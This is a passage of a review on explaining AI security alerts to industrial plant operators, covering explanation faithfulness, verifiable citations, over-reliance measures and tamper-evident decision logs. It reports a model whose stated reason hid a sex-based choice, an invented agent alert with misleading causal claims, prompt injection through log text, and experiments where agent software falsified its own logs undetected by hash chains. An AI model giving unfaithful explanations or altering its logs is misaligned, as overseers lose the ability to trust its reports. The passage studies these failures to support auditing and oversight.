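If the predictors are right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 85 per cent with it, the gain is 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 25 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent, so their explanations contained information about how they decide. But between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve a car away from four men, and its explanation was that this avoided active intervention. When the researchers swapped the sexes of the two groups, it chose to swerve.

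Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanation helped more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This is a reason for caution when a language model explains a separate anomaly detector's alarms, since the language model has no direct access to the detector's inner workings.

Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, tested justifications on industrial traffic. They gave GPT-4o messages in Modbus, a common language for industrial controllers, reduced to six fields such as the type of command and the time since the last message. The model first labelled each message normal or critical. In a separate step, it received that label and had to copy the fields that supported it, word for word. The researchers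 then ran the first step again on altered messages:

- With only the cited fields left, the label stayed the same in 95.6 per cent of cases.
- With the cited fields removed, the label changed in 73.2 per cent of cases.
- The model also proposed a single edit that should reverse the label, but the edit worked in only 23.4 per cent of cases.

The cited fields usually mattered to the decision. Removing them changed 95 per cent of the critical labels but only 44 per cent of the normal ones, so the reasons for dismissing a message were less reliable than the reasons for flagging it. Some of the labels may have changed simply because there were fewer fields, and removing random fields for comparison would test this. The proposed edits failed so often that operators should not see them.

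GPT-4o found 96.3 per cent of the critical messages in one dataset, against 88.2 per cent for the best conventional model. In the other dataset it found them all, but its scores imply that it also flagged about 3.9 per cent of normal messages. At one message a second, that would be more than 3,300 false alerts a day. Each answer took about 0.9 seconds. A language model therefore seems better suited to examining alarms from a faster detector than to reading all the traffic. Kong and colleagues propose it only as an aid to human review.

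### How analysts rated the explanations

*PAIEL*, a February 2026 workshop paper by Kaneko, Okada and colleagues, describes a system that explains individual network packets to security analysts. The system reads the packet's command code and looks up its official definition in a database. It then searches the protocol's specification for related passages, shortens them and gives everything to a language model. This prevents some basic errors. When one packet wrote the value 12 to a file, the language model alone mistook the 12 for the length of the data, but it interpreted the value correctly when given the specification.

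Seven analysts compared PAIEL with the same kind of language model without the added information, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Question | Language model alone | PAIEL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would like to use it | 2.57 | 4.29 |
| Helps to understand the impact faster | 3.86 | 4.57 |
| Accurate and reliable | 3.50 | 3.83 |
| Readable and comprehensible | 3.71 | 3.29 |
| Helps to tell normal from abnormal traffic | 3.43 | 3.29 |

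The survey by Ndichu and colleagues reports that analysts found PAIEL's explanations more accurate and actionable. That is a generous summary. The analysts clearly wanted to use PAIEL and felt faster with it, but the gain in accuracy was small and some found the detail overwhelming. PAIEL was no better at helping them separate normal from abnormal traffic, the judgement an operator needs before isolating a controller. (The difference of 0.14 amounts to a single point from one analyst.)

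Kaneko and colleagues also report a "faithfulness" score, which they define as the share of statements that the retrieved documents support. The score was 0.88 for BACnet, a protocol used in buildings, and 0.70 for DNP3, which is common in the power industry. The score does not measure whether an explanation matches why a detector raised the alarm.

Other systems in the survey have similar limits. Six experts gave the explanations of LogPrompt, which analyses computer logs, average ratings of 4.19 to 4.50 out of 5 for usefulness and readability, but its F1 score in a separate anomaly-detection test was at most 0.45. People can evidently like a system's explanations even when it is poor at detection. HuntGPT, which adds a language model to a detector and its attributions, reportedly cut investigation time by 37 per cent in a small evaluation. In a trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot, 149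 novices worked 26 per cent faster and were 7 per cent more accurate, but the trial was unblinded and Microsoft was testing its own product. Of the survey's 20 core studies of language models, only this trial and the ten-month GPT-4 study provide evidence from industry use.

### Claims that the operator can check

Since an operator cannot verify a model's account of its own reasoning, it is more practical to make the explanation verifiable without it. Ndichu and colleagues list mandatory citations among the defences against hallucinations, statements that a language model has made up. A company could set these rules:

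1. Every factual claim cites one log line or reading, with its source, time and value.
2. Ordinary software looks up each citation and withholds any claim that does not match the record.
3. Every claim that one event caused another needs a citation of its own.
4. The explanation names a harmless cause that would produce the same records, and a check that would tell the two apart.

The third rule is easy to overlook. In this invented alert for the Sunday night at the water plant, the agent writes: "An intruder is using the maintenance laptop to change the chlorine dosing. Isolate the controller." It cites four records:

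| Claim | Cited record | True? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chlorine reading fell sharply | Analyser, 02:14:05, 0.2 mg/l, down from 0.5 | Yes |
| The dosing pump sped up | Controller log, 02:14:20, 50 to 80 per cent | Yes |
| The maintenance laptop connected | Network log, 02:14:50, session opened | Yes |
| The laptop does not normally connect on Sundays | Access log, no Sunday session in 12 months | Yes |

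Every citation passes the automatic check, but none of the records shows the laptop changing anything. The pump sped up 30 seconds before the laptop connected, so this session cannot have caused the change. The third rule would have required the agent to cite a command from the laptop to the pump, but the network log shows that the laptop sent no commands and only read values.

The records fit Saturday's faulty analyser just as well, but they don't rule out an attack, because an intruder could have falsified the chlorine reading by another route. A hand test of the water and a call to the technician would help the operator tell a fault from an attack, and neither requires her to know why the model recommended isolation.

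An agent's citations can leave out records that contradict its conclusion, so the operator needs access to the full log around the alarm. If an intruder has altered a reading, a false claim that cites it can pass the check. Ndichu and colleagues also warn of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a log entry or document and a language model treats it as an instruction. At least one piece of evidence for a disruptive action should therefore come from a source that the suspected intruder could not have reached.

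Checking citations takes time. Ndichu and colleagues propose a simple measure of whether an assistant saves any:

Net investigation velocity = time without the assistant ÷ (model's running time + checking + switching between tools + remaining work)

Suppose an investigation takes 12 minutes by hand. With the agent, running the model and switching between tools take one minute in total, the remaining work takes five, and checking each cited claim takes one. An explanation with four claims brings the total to 10 minutes and the velocity to 1.2. With eight claims, the total is 14 minutes and the velocity is 0.86, so the agent slows the operator down. The company should ask for the few claims the recommendation depends on and leave the rest in the log.

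### Getting the same explanation twice

A language model usually picks each piece of text partly at random, so the same alert can produce different reasons on different runs, and sometimes a different recommendation. Both Kong et al. and Young reduced this variation by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero and fixing the seed, the starting number for random choices. Not every provider supports a fixed seed, and neither setting helps if the provider changes the model.

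Providers can update a model without changing its name, which is one possible reason for the large gap between the two DeepSeek-R1 results. An auditor who resubmits the Sunday-night alert nine months later may therefore get a different explanation and be unable to tell whether chance or an update caused the difference. The cited readings and log lines would still be the same if the company had kept them.

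## Presenting explanations to operators and measuring their trust

An explanation can accurately describe how the model reached its recommendation and cite genuine log lines, yet still leave the operator unsure whether to stop the pumps. It helps her only if she gets better at telling the system's right recommendations from its wrong ones. In some experiments, explanations instead made people accept more of the right recommendations and more of the wrong ones.

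### What practitioners ask for

Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 people who use, build or manage security tools for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (2023). They concluded that false positives put practitioners off machine learning more than difficulty following its reasoning, which security researchers often assume is why practitioners avoid it. The counts alone don't settle this, because ten interviewees named a tool's effectiveness as a factor in choosing it and ten named its usability, which includes understanding its output. But interviewees said they would throw out a tool that raised too many false alarms, while they put up with missed attacks because every tool misses some and another tool may catch them. A good explanation therefore probably won't persuade operators to keep a detector that raises too many false alarms.

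Interviewees generally found rules easier to understand than machine learning, but a rule can be obscure to everyone except its author. One manager described staff searching for a rule's author to ask what an alert meant. This qualifies Rudin's case for readable models. A company that chooses such a model should store each rule with its author's name and a sentence on its purpose.

Mink and colleagues also described four kinds of explanation: highlighted inputs, a confidence score, similar past cases, and the history of the suspicious file or machine. Between 14 and 16 of the 18 interviewees liked each kind at first. Ten wanted explanations for checking the model and nine for understanding the event, but nobody thought a confidence score would help them understand the event. One manager compared a machine-learning alert to "a check engine light", because staff learn that something is wrong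 but have to find out what. The interviewees wanted to know what the alert was connected to and what to do next. They also worried that a wrong explanation could lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack.

They disagreed about recommended actions. One manager wanted to be told which addresses and ports to block, although he thought such advice risky. Another pointed out that the SOC already had playbooks, response plans that management has often approved in advance. One engineer wanted to see how 50 experienced colleagues had rated similar alerts. That could save time, but it would spread any mistake the 50 shared.

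Only two of the 18 participants were security analysts and seven were managers, so the study may reveal more about how companies choose tools than about how people use them on shift. Eriksson and Grov, in *Towards XAI in the SOC* (2022), interviewed ten people who work in or support a SOC and showed them an alert about an intruder scanning a network. One version of the alert came from a signature, and the others came from a neural network, with no explanation, with LIME or with SHAP. The interviewees saw no advantage in analysis time for either kind of alert. Many wanted to know more about how the model worked in general, information the researchers had planned to withhold.

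One interviewee liked that LIME and SHAP pointed to values he would never have thought of checking. One of these, in SHAP's list, was a packet's "time to live", a counter that limits how far it can travel. That may be a real sign of a scan or a quirk of the laboratory dataset, and an analyst cannot tell which from the explanation. Eriksson and Grov collected opinions but did not measure decisions.

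In industrial control, the main difficulty comes after the alarm. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025), in *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, interviewed 18 practitioners, who often struggled with diagnosis and other work beyond detecting anomalies. Limited data collection and low trust in vendors' technology were among the barriers to adopting AI. An earlier poster on this research (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) also lists regulatory requirements. The interviewees included engineers, vendors and consultants, so they did not all work in a control room. Still, a detector that was more accurate but explained its alarms no better would leave them with the work they find hard.

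### What the screen should show before a shutdown

Suppose the water plant's score on the Sunday night rises to 0.98 and the software requests approval to stop the pumps that supply the town. The interviews and the tests of explanation methods suggest showing the operator a screen with eight items.

| Item | At the water plant |
| --- | --- |
| The action and its effect on the process | "Stop both pumps to the town. The water tower holds about six hours' supply." |
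| The conflict behind the alarm, in the plant's own terms | "Chlorine still reads 0.2 mg/l, although the dosing pump has run at 80 per cent since 02:14." |
| A reading that does not come through the suspect network | "Hand test of the water: not yet done." |
| Evidence against an attack | "A technician replaced the chlorine analyser on Saturday. The laptop has sent no commands." |
| A check that can tell a fault from an attack | "Test a sample (5 minutes), then call the technician." |
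| The record of earlier requests | "Of the last 40 requests like this one, 1 was a real attack." |
| A smaller step | "Switch the dosing to manual and end the remote session." |
| The deadline, and what happens without an answer | "This request lapses at 02:45. The block on the laptop stays." |

The independent reading matters because intruders may control what the operator sees, as in the attacks on US water and energy systems that Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes. A reading from the same controller as the rest of the screen adds nothing. Someone should read a gauge or test a sample and type in the result, and the software could keep the "approve" button locked until then. At a site with nobody on duty, the screen should at least show that there is no independent reading.

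The table omits the score of 0.98 because an operator can easily mistake it for a 98 per cent chance of an attack. The record of earlier requests gives her a better starting point, and Eriksson and Grov's interviewees also wanted to see how a signature or model had performed. A record of 1 in 40 may tempt her to refuse everything, so the check should appear next to it.

An attribution should appear one click further down, and only if it has passed the correctness test. Engineers can write most of the other items in advance for each possible shutdown, including the effect on the process and the check. The screen then shows a step from an approved playbook instead of advice the software generated on the spot. Evidence that an event is not an attack takes more work to provide, because the security system needs access to maintenance records.

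Operators should try the screen on replayed alarms from their own plant before the software can request shutdowns. Fung and colleagues recommend interactive pilot projects of this kind to make models more transparent to practitioners. A pilot also gives the company data on how its operators make decisions.

### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting wrong recommendations, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones. A company can measure both from a set of test cases with known answers:

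Over-reliance = wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations

Under-reliance = right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations

In a hypothetical test, an operator reviews 100 shutdown recommendations, 80 of them correct. She reviews one set without explanations and a comparable set with them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 80 | 60 | 76 |
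| Wrong recommendations accepted (false shutdowns), out of 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 72 | 80 |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 80% |
| Under-reliance | 25% | 5% |

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions from 72 to 80 per cent, which a vendor could truthfully advertise, but they also doubled the number of false shutdowns. An operator who approved everything without reading it would also be right 80 per cent of the time, so an operator who sees explanations adds nothing to the software's accuracy.

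Explanations have also made her a weaker check on the software, because she accepts more recommendations without being better at distinguishing right ones from wrong ones. Without explanations, she accepts 75 per cent of right recommendations and 40 per cent of wrong ones, a ratio of 1.9. With explanations, she accepts 95 per cent and 80 per cent, a ratio of 1.2.

Whether that is harmful depends on how often the recommendations are right. In the earlier cost example only about 2 per cent of alarms were real. Out of 1,000 shutdown requests with 20 real attacks, the same acceptance rates would give these results:

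- Without explanations, the operator stops 15 attacks and orders 392 false shutdowns.
- With explanations, she stops 19 attacks and orders 784 false shutdowns.

With the costs in that example, the explanations save money only if more than one recommendation in six is right. A test in which 80 per cent are right would therefore make them look worthwhile, even though the plant would lose money on them. Operators would probably also accept recommendations at different rates in the plant, since people grow sceptical when most alarms are false. A realistic mix is impractical because the test would need 1,000 cases to include 20 real attacks. The company can instead include more attacks than the plant would see, without telling the operators how many, and report over-reliance and under-reliance separately so that it can recalculate the costs for the plant's own mix of alarms.

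Acceptance alone doesn't prove reliance, because the operator may have reached the same conclusion by herself. Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures in 2023 that use her judgement before she sees the recommendation:

Justified switching = cases in which she changes a wrong judgement to a right recommendation ÷ cases in which she was wrong and the software was right

Justified holding = cases in which she keeps a right judgement against a wrong recommendation ÷ cases in which she was right and the software was wrong

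If an operator switches to the software's correct answer in 15 of 20 cases and keeps her own correct answer in 4 of the 10 cases where the software is wrong, the rates are 75 and 40 per cent. She usually accepts correct advice, but she also gives up her own correct judgement in six of the ten cases where the advice is wrong.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) uses an experiment that reveals the AI's prediction and its explanation in stages. A company can do the same by recording the operator's decision before the AI's recommendation, after it, and again after the explanation. Otherwise it may credit the explanation with an improvement that came from the recommendation.

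Trust needs to be measured separately, for example by asking the operator to estimate, for every test case, how likely the recommendation is to be right. Suppose 80 per cent of the recommendations are right, and her estimates average 92 per cent for the right ones and 88 per cent for the wrong ones. Her overall average is about 91 per cent, so she trusts the system a little too much. The gap of only four points between the two averages is the greater concern, because it means that her trust hardly distinguishes good recommendations from bad ones. A questionnaire at the end of the shift would not detect this problem.

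A correct decision doesn't show that the operator understood the alarm. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 analysts in a European SOC six cases based on real alarms from their own workplace. The analysts had to decide whether each was a true or false alarm and explain why in their own words. They decided correctly in 83 per cent of cases, but only 39 per cent of their explanations gave the actual root cause. Neither expertise nor self-confidence predicted who would explain well. Some analysts complained of missing information although they had all the tools they needed to find it.

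Twelve analysts in one SOC cannot represent all SOCs. But if trained staff often make the right decision for a wrong or vague reason, an operator who decides correctly in a drill may not do so when the next alarm looks slightly different. Drills should therefore require operators to state the suspected cause as well as their decision.

To detect a rise in over-reliance from 40 to 60 per cent with reasonable confidence, a company needs operators' responses to about 100 wrong recommendations for each version of the screen. One operator's decisions tend to resemble each other, so 100 cases from one person provide less information than ten each from ten people. A single water plant may not have enough operators, so utilities that use the same product would do better to pool their results.

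### Experiments with security alerts

Few experiments have measured how explanations affect security decisions. Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four styles of explanation. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students classified simulated alerts as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives, with an AI recommendation for each. Every participant saw four alerts in each style, in a varying order. The counterfactual style had sliders for adjusting details of the alert to see how the recommendation would change. The combined style showed a confidence bar and revealed the reasons on request.

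| Explanation | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) | Judgement changed after reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Reasons in prose | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Combined | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

The 17-point gap between the combined version and the confidence display comes to about 16 of 96 decisions. Prose was the fastest to read, and according to Rajhans, novices sometimes accepted it uncritically. Counterfactuals made people look more closely, at the price of the highest workload. (Rajhans works at Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software, though the study used a prototype.)

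The statistics behind the ranking are surprisingly strong. With four alerts per style, a participant could score only 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, so chance should have scattered the scores widely. The F statistic compares the differences between styles with the remaining variation among participants. If each answer were an independent draw, averages like these would typically give an F of about 3, which is borderline significant. Rajhans reports 18.42, which would require participants to have scored almost alike within each style. Rajhans advises caution because the sample is small, and the ranking is best treated as a hypothesis.

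The experiment didn't include a version without an explanation, so it can't show that explanations help at all. The paper also doesn't report how often people accepted wrong recommendations. Its "trust calibration" measure is a questionnaire score that rises with trust, whether or not that trust is warranted.

Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tested ContextBuddy, an assistant that selects which information about an alert is worth looking at. It learned what to select from the investigations of simulated analysts. It shows evidence for and against each type of attack, calculated with SHAP, but does not recommend an answer. Of the 13 participants, 12 had never used an intrusion detection system. They classified four alerts with all the information on the screen, four with only ContextBuddy's selection, and four while free to switch between the two.

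| | All information | ContextBuddy's selection | Free to switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct classifications | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Difficult false alarms recognised | 0 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Average time per alert | 187 s | 142 s | 183 s |
| Trust in the explanations | 5.23 | 4.95 | 4.94 |

The gain of 21 points is statistically significant (p = 0.008) and the effect is large (r = 0.83). People who saw the selection also did better than ContextBuddy alone, which classified 75 per cent correctly. The results on false alarms are the most relevant to a plant. Nobody recognised the difficult false alarm when the screen showed everything, but about half did when it showed less. People trusted the explanations slightly less when they performed best, so a company that chose its screen by a trust questionnaire could have picked the worse one.

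Participants also rated their trust in the explanations for the version that showed all the information, so that version appears to have included explanations too. If so, the improvement came from leaving information out. The version that let participants switch may look worse than it is, because everyone did it last and may have been tired. Each version also contained only one difficult false alarm, so the figure of 7 out of 13 depends heavily on which alerts the researchers chose.

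Neither study settles the main question for a control room, because both used simulated or recorded office-style alerts, where mistakes had no consequences and nobody could leave the screen to test the water itself. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) outlines an experiment with 25 students and 15 practitioners that may provide more evidence, but the human trial is still only planned.

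### When explanations help and when they only persuade

Experiments outside security are larger and address the question more directly. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), people judged the tone of reviews and answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, much as with the operator in the example of 100 recommendations.

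Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) reported a more hopeful result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Participants solved mazes with an AI that suggested an exit and sometimes explained its choice. When a maze was hard to solve but the explanation made the answer easy to check, people caught more of the AI's mistakes. The benefit shrank or disappeared when the explanation was itself hard to follow. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against what they gain from it.

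These results are compatible because the explanations differ in whether people can check them. A reader can trace a highlighted route through a maze to see whether it reaches the exit or runs into a wall, but has no such test for highlighted words in a review. Similarly, an operator at the water plant can check the engineer's drain-valve rule by looking at the valve, whereas the SHAP shares for the same alarm may only make the alarm seem better founded.

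Other experiments suggest further conditions under which explanations mislead:

- According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people tend to believe long, plausible prose without examining whether it is accurate or consistent.
- *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites a stock-trading experiment with an AI that was confident but wrong. People followed it more often when it explained itself with similar examples than with rules or highlighted inputs.
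- Under time pressure, AI suggestions may speed up decisions and make them less accurate, as *From Text to Trust* (2025) notes.

The result on examples is awkward, because 16 of the 18 practitioners in Mink's study liked the idea of seeing similar past cases. A company that shows such cases should include one that turned out to be a false alarm. All three conditions could easily occur together in a control room at night, with a fluent language-model agent, a high score and an attack that seems to be spreading.

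Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled about a hundred experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and the losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. By the same comparison, combinations tended to do better when the people alone outperformed the AI, and worse when the AI alone outperformed the people. Explanations made no significant difference on average.

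An average over so many tasks can hide cases like the hard mazes, and conditions at a water plant favour combining the operator with the software. The operator can find information that is unavailable to the detector, so if 98 per cent of alarms are false, her judgement after checking should easily beat the software's. She loses that advantage if she only reads the screen. It would also shrink if the system were nearly always right, because her occasional refusals could then do more harm than good. A company should keep testing whether human approval still improves decisions as its detectors get better.

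### Reducing over-reliance

The best-known remedy for over-reliance is to ask operators for their own judgement before showing them the software's. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and other designs that force people to think first. The designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people gave the worst ratings to those that reduced it most. A company that chooses an interface by operator preference may therefore end up with the least effective one.

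Singh and colleagues warn that holding back the recommendation can also cause under-reliance, particularly among experienced analysts who already distrust AI. In the example of 100 recommendations, a more sceptical operator who accepted only 40 right ones and 4 wrong ones would have halved the false shutdowns but missed 40 real attacks instead of 20. An evaluation of any remedy has to measure both error rates.

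A shutdown request also gives away part of the answer, because the operator knows that the software suspects an attack as soon as it contacts her. The company can limit this by first presenting the request as a conflict between readings, and asking whether she thinks a sensor fault, a process fault or an intruder caused it. The procedure could run as follows:

1. The software blocks the suspicious connection without waiting.
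2. The operator sees the conflicting readings, selects the likeliest cause and says how sure she is.
3. She carries out the check and enters the result.
4. The software shows its recommendation, the evidence on both sides and the effect of a shutdown.
5. She decides, and if she has changed her mind she enters the fact that changed it.

If steps 2 and 5 together take two minutes, a detector that raises 526 false alarms a year creates about 18 hours of extra work a year, which is manageable for a plant. A SOC with 1,000 alerts a day would need an extra 33 hours of work every day. The procedure therefore suits requests to isolate a controller or stop a pump, but routine alerts need a shorter one. Because two minutes can also matter during a fast attack, the block comes first.

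The typed reason should stay short. Given Moosmann's results, nobody should assume that it is the true cause of the alarm, or even of the decision. It is still useful because an operator who cannot name a fact that changed her mind may notice that she has simply given in.

Some remedies take less time. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) cites an experiment in which a tutorial on an AI system's limitations reduced over-reliance. For the water plant, a tutorial could replay the events of the Sunday night and show how a new analyser causes the detector to make an error. Rajhans recommends showing such limits on the screen when they apply, for example by warning that the training data did not include this type of device. The company should show this warning selectively, because operators will stop reading one that appears on every alarm.

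*Adjust for Trust* proposes giving supporting explanations only when the user's trust is low. The idea is that they can stop a sceptical user from rejecting a good recommendation, but do more harm when she already trusts the system. A control room would need to measure trust during the shift, and giving the operator more supporting explanations whenever she hesitates could push her into approving an unnecessary shutdown. For irreversible or expensive actions, the company should instead show her the strongest evidence against an attack whenever she is about to approve quickly.

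The plant can check whether these measures work by repeating its staged-alarm test during ordinary shifts. If operators still approve most of the false alarms after training and a change of screen, their approval does not protect the town's water supply. The company should then stop the software from requesting shutdowns and limit it to blocking connections and raising alarms.

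## Keeping records from which a shutdown can be reconstructed

Suppose the operator at the water plant approved the request to stop the town's pumps, and the alarm was false. When an auditor arrives nine months later, the vendor has retrained the detector and the operator only roughly remembers the night, so the auditor has to work from the decision record.

### What the record has to contain

Each item in the record answers a different question.

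| Item | Question | On the Sunday night |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw inputs | What did the detector receive? | All readings and network messages from the hour before the request |
| Context | What did the software know about the plant? | No maintenance entry, last update on Friday |
| Versions of model, prompt and policy | Which software and rules produced the decision? | Detector 4.2, prompt 17, shutdown threshold 0.98 and the manager who set it |
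| Scores | Did the score reach the threshold? | 0.94 at 02:14, 0.98 at 02:25 |
| Rejected options | What else could the software have proposed? | Manual dosing, ranked second |
| Commands and results | What did the software order, and what did the equipment do? | "Stop pumps 1 and 2", with a confirmation from each |
| Explanation as shown | What did the operator know when she decided? | The exact text and layout of her screen |
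| Operator's actions | What did she check, and what did she decide? | No water test entered, "approve" pressed |
| Timestamps | In what order did this happen? | Times from synchronised clocks |
| Identity of the software | Did the software or a person send the command? | An account that no employee can use |

Shutdown records can easily omit the options that were rejected. *Brain API* (2026) describes a system that chooses among possible actions under a policy, and compares that system's decision records with an ordinary log of what a checker admitted or rejected. Of six questions an auditor might ask, all six could be answered from the decision records and two from the log. The log did not show which alternatives existed or contain enough information to re-derive the choice. The system's designers wrote the questions, which favours their system, but alternatives also matter at the plant,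 where the shutdown was probably avoidable if manual dosing was available.

The record of an approval should state what the person approved. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example of a firm that requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment. Someone confirms an email in the agent's chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions has no permission for that recipient and file. The email therefore breaks the policy, although the agent's log contains a confirmation. At the water plant, an approval should name the pumps and the command, and a system other than the security software should store it. Otherwise, the operator may have approved "containment" without agreeing to stop both pumps.

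The joint OT guidance also recommends that logs identify the AI separately from people. In Zhao's example, the mail server shows four emails with attachments sent from the agent's account, but the agent's log shows three. A person could have used the same account, so the auditor cannot tell whether the agent or a person sent the fourth.

### How a hash chain reveals changes

A hash function turns data of any length into a short code. Even a tiny change to the data gives a different code, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find other data with the same code. In a hash chain, each entry's code also depends on the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what AI agents may do, builds its chain this way:

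1. The software gives each new entry the next sequence number.
2. It combines the previous entry's hash, the sequence number and the new entry's contents.
3. It calculates the hash of the combination and stores it with the entry.
4. To check the log, an auditor recalculates every hash from the beginning and looks for the first mismatch.

In symbols, hashᵢ = H(hashᵢ₋₁, i, entryᵢ), where H is the hash function.

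In a toy version of the chain, each entry is coded as a number. Starting from 1, we calculate each new hash by multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the entry's number and keeping the last three digits. After the false shutdown, someone changes "water test: none" (0) to "water test: done" (1).

| Entry | Stored hash | Recalculated after the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score of 98 | 105 | 105 |
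| Water test | 735 | 736 |
| Approved (1) | 146 | 153 |

The mismatch begins at the altered entry and continues to the end. Someone could easily alter an entry without changing the toy function's output, so real systems use functions such as SHA-256.

A hash chain does not stop someone who controls the whole log from changing an entry and recalculating everything after it. To detect this, the company has to regularly deposit the latest hash with an outside party, such as a timestamping service. If it does so once a day, up to a day's entries can still be rewritten undetected. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an auditor still has to trust the company if the log is kept within the company's own systems.

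Deleting the latest entries can also go unnoticed. The log check in *PerceptFence* (2026), a tool that filters what AI assistants see on a shared screen, accepts a log with its last entries missing, and even an empty one. A hash stored separately would reveal the deletion only if it covered the missing entries.

A hash chain also cannot reveal an event that the software never logged, or an entry that was false from the start. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a coding agent's control software falsify its own log while it ran. In 14 runs the software left out a reply from the language model, and in another 14 it invented a sentence. The hash chain passed the check in all 28 runs.

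Zhao shows that signatures and chains cannot prove that every action reached a log. *Mandato* (2026), which presents a system that enforces signed permissions for AI agents, claims that the system's log lets an auditor verify completeness as well as integrity, but this can be true only of the entries the log received.

### A second record

Reading a log more carefully doesn't reliably reveal whether it has been altered. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records and had three people read every copy, altered and untouched. The majority verdict was "altered" for 37 per cent of the altered records and 10 per cent of the untouched ones.

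A second record that the agent's software could not write to worked much better. It contained the traffic between that software and the language model, the programs that ran and the files that changed. The researchers compared it with the agent's own log, looking for entries that appeared in only one of them. Using rules fixed in advance, they detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched records. The comparison also exposed faults in logs that nobody had tampered with. One widely used agent program had left the model's tool calls out of its log in 19 of 28 runs.

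All these tests used coding agents on short tasks, but a plant already has equipment that could keep a second record. The firewall can log each block, and the pump controllers can log each command they receive. An auditor who finds a "stop" command in pump 2's log but not in the security software's log knows that the software's log is incomplete or the command came from elsewhere. The firewall's administrator should not be able to edit the security software's log, and vice versa.

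Two records can agree and both be wrong if the data was falsified before it reached either of them. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues changed a failed software test to a pass before the model or the agent's log received the result. The log of model traffic also showed a pass, and only the test program's own exit code revealed the failure. At the plant, a compromised controller could similarly send the same false chlorine value to the detector and the archive. A dated hand test of the water would provide the independent check that the exit code provided in the experiment.

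Proving a breach usually takes less evidence than proving compliance. A single shutdown with no matching entry in a complete approval log disproves the claim that "a person approves every shutdown". To support the claim, the company must show that it recorded every shutdown and that each one had an approval. If a required record is missing, Zhao's method marks the claim as undecidable and identifies the missing record. This is fairer than treating a lost log as proof of a violation, but the company should still be accountable for the loss.

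### Whether auditability needs explainability

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016; final version in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review*, 2017) makes the best-known case that an authority can check automated decisions without being able to read the rule behind them. It argues that publishing a program's source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient. With machine learning, the code may show only how the program learned, and readers still cannot tell whether the published rule decided a particular case.

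Their alternative is procedural regularity, which requires that:

- the same policy applies to every case;
- the decision-maker fixes and records the policy before knowing the cases;
- anyone with the policy and the inputs can reproduce the decision;
- no interested party controls any random choices.

Suppose the auditor loads detector 4.2, feeds it the stored readings and gets 0.98 again. The approved policy was to request a shutdown at that score, so the replay shows that the software behaved as the company had specified, even if nobody can explain the neural network. If the replay gives 0.71, either the record is wrong or a different model was running.

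Random choices need not prevent reconstruction, because a program can generate them all from one stored seed. Kroll and colleagues also want the seed to be beyond the decision-maker's control, because otherwise someone could rerun the program with different seeds until it gives a convenient result.

The case against relying on replay is that a system can follow a bad rule perfectly. Kroll and colleagues accept this, and call sound reasoning "a separate challenge" from procedural regularity. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies that technical tools cannot guarantee the absence of bias, because its causes often lie in society and not in the code. The water plant has a similar problem, since the fault was in the analyser and a perfect replay would reproduce the mistake.

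Explaining the model may not fill this gap. Babic and Cohen (2024) argue that current explanation methods often cannot reveal the reasons for a decision or support a legal or moral judgement about it. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue that people tend to judge a described rule by intuition, while machine learning is often valuable because it finds patterns that defy intuition. They recommend also explaining how the developers built the model. For a detector, that would include the training data, the known weaknesses and the reasons for the threshold.

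| Question about the shutdown | Replay | Explanation that has passed a fidelity test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did this version give this score for these inputs? | Yes | No |
| Did the software follow the approved policy? | Yes | No |
| Which inputs drove the score? | Only if the auditor changes inputs and reruns the model | Yes, within its measured error |
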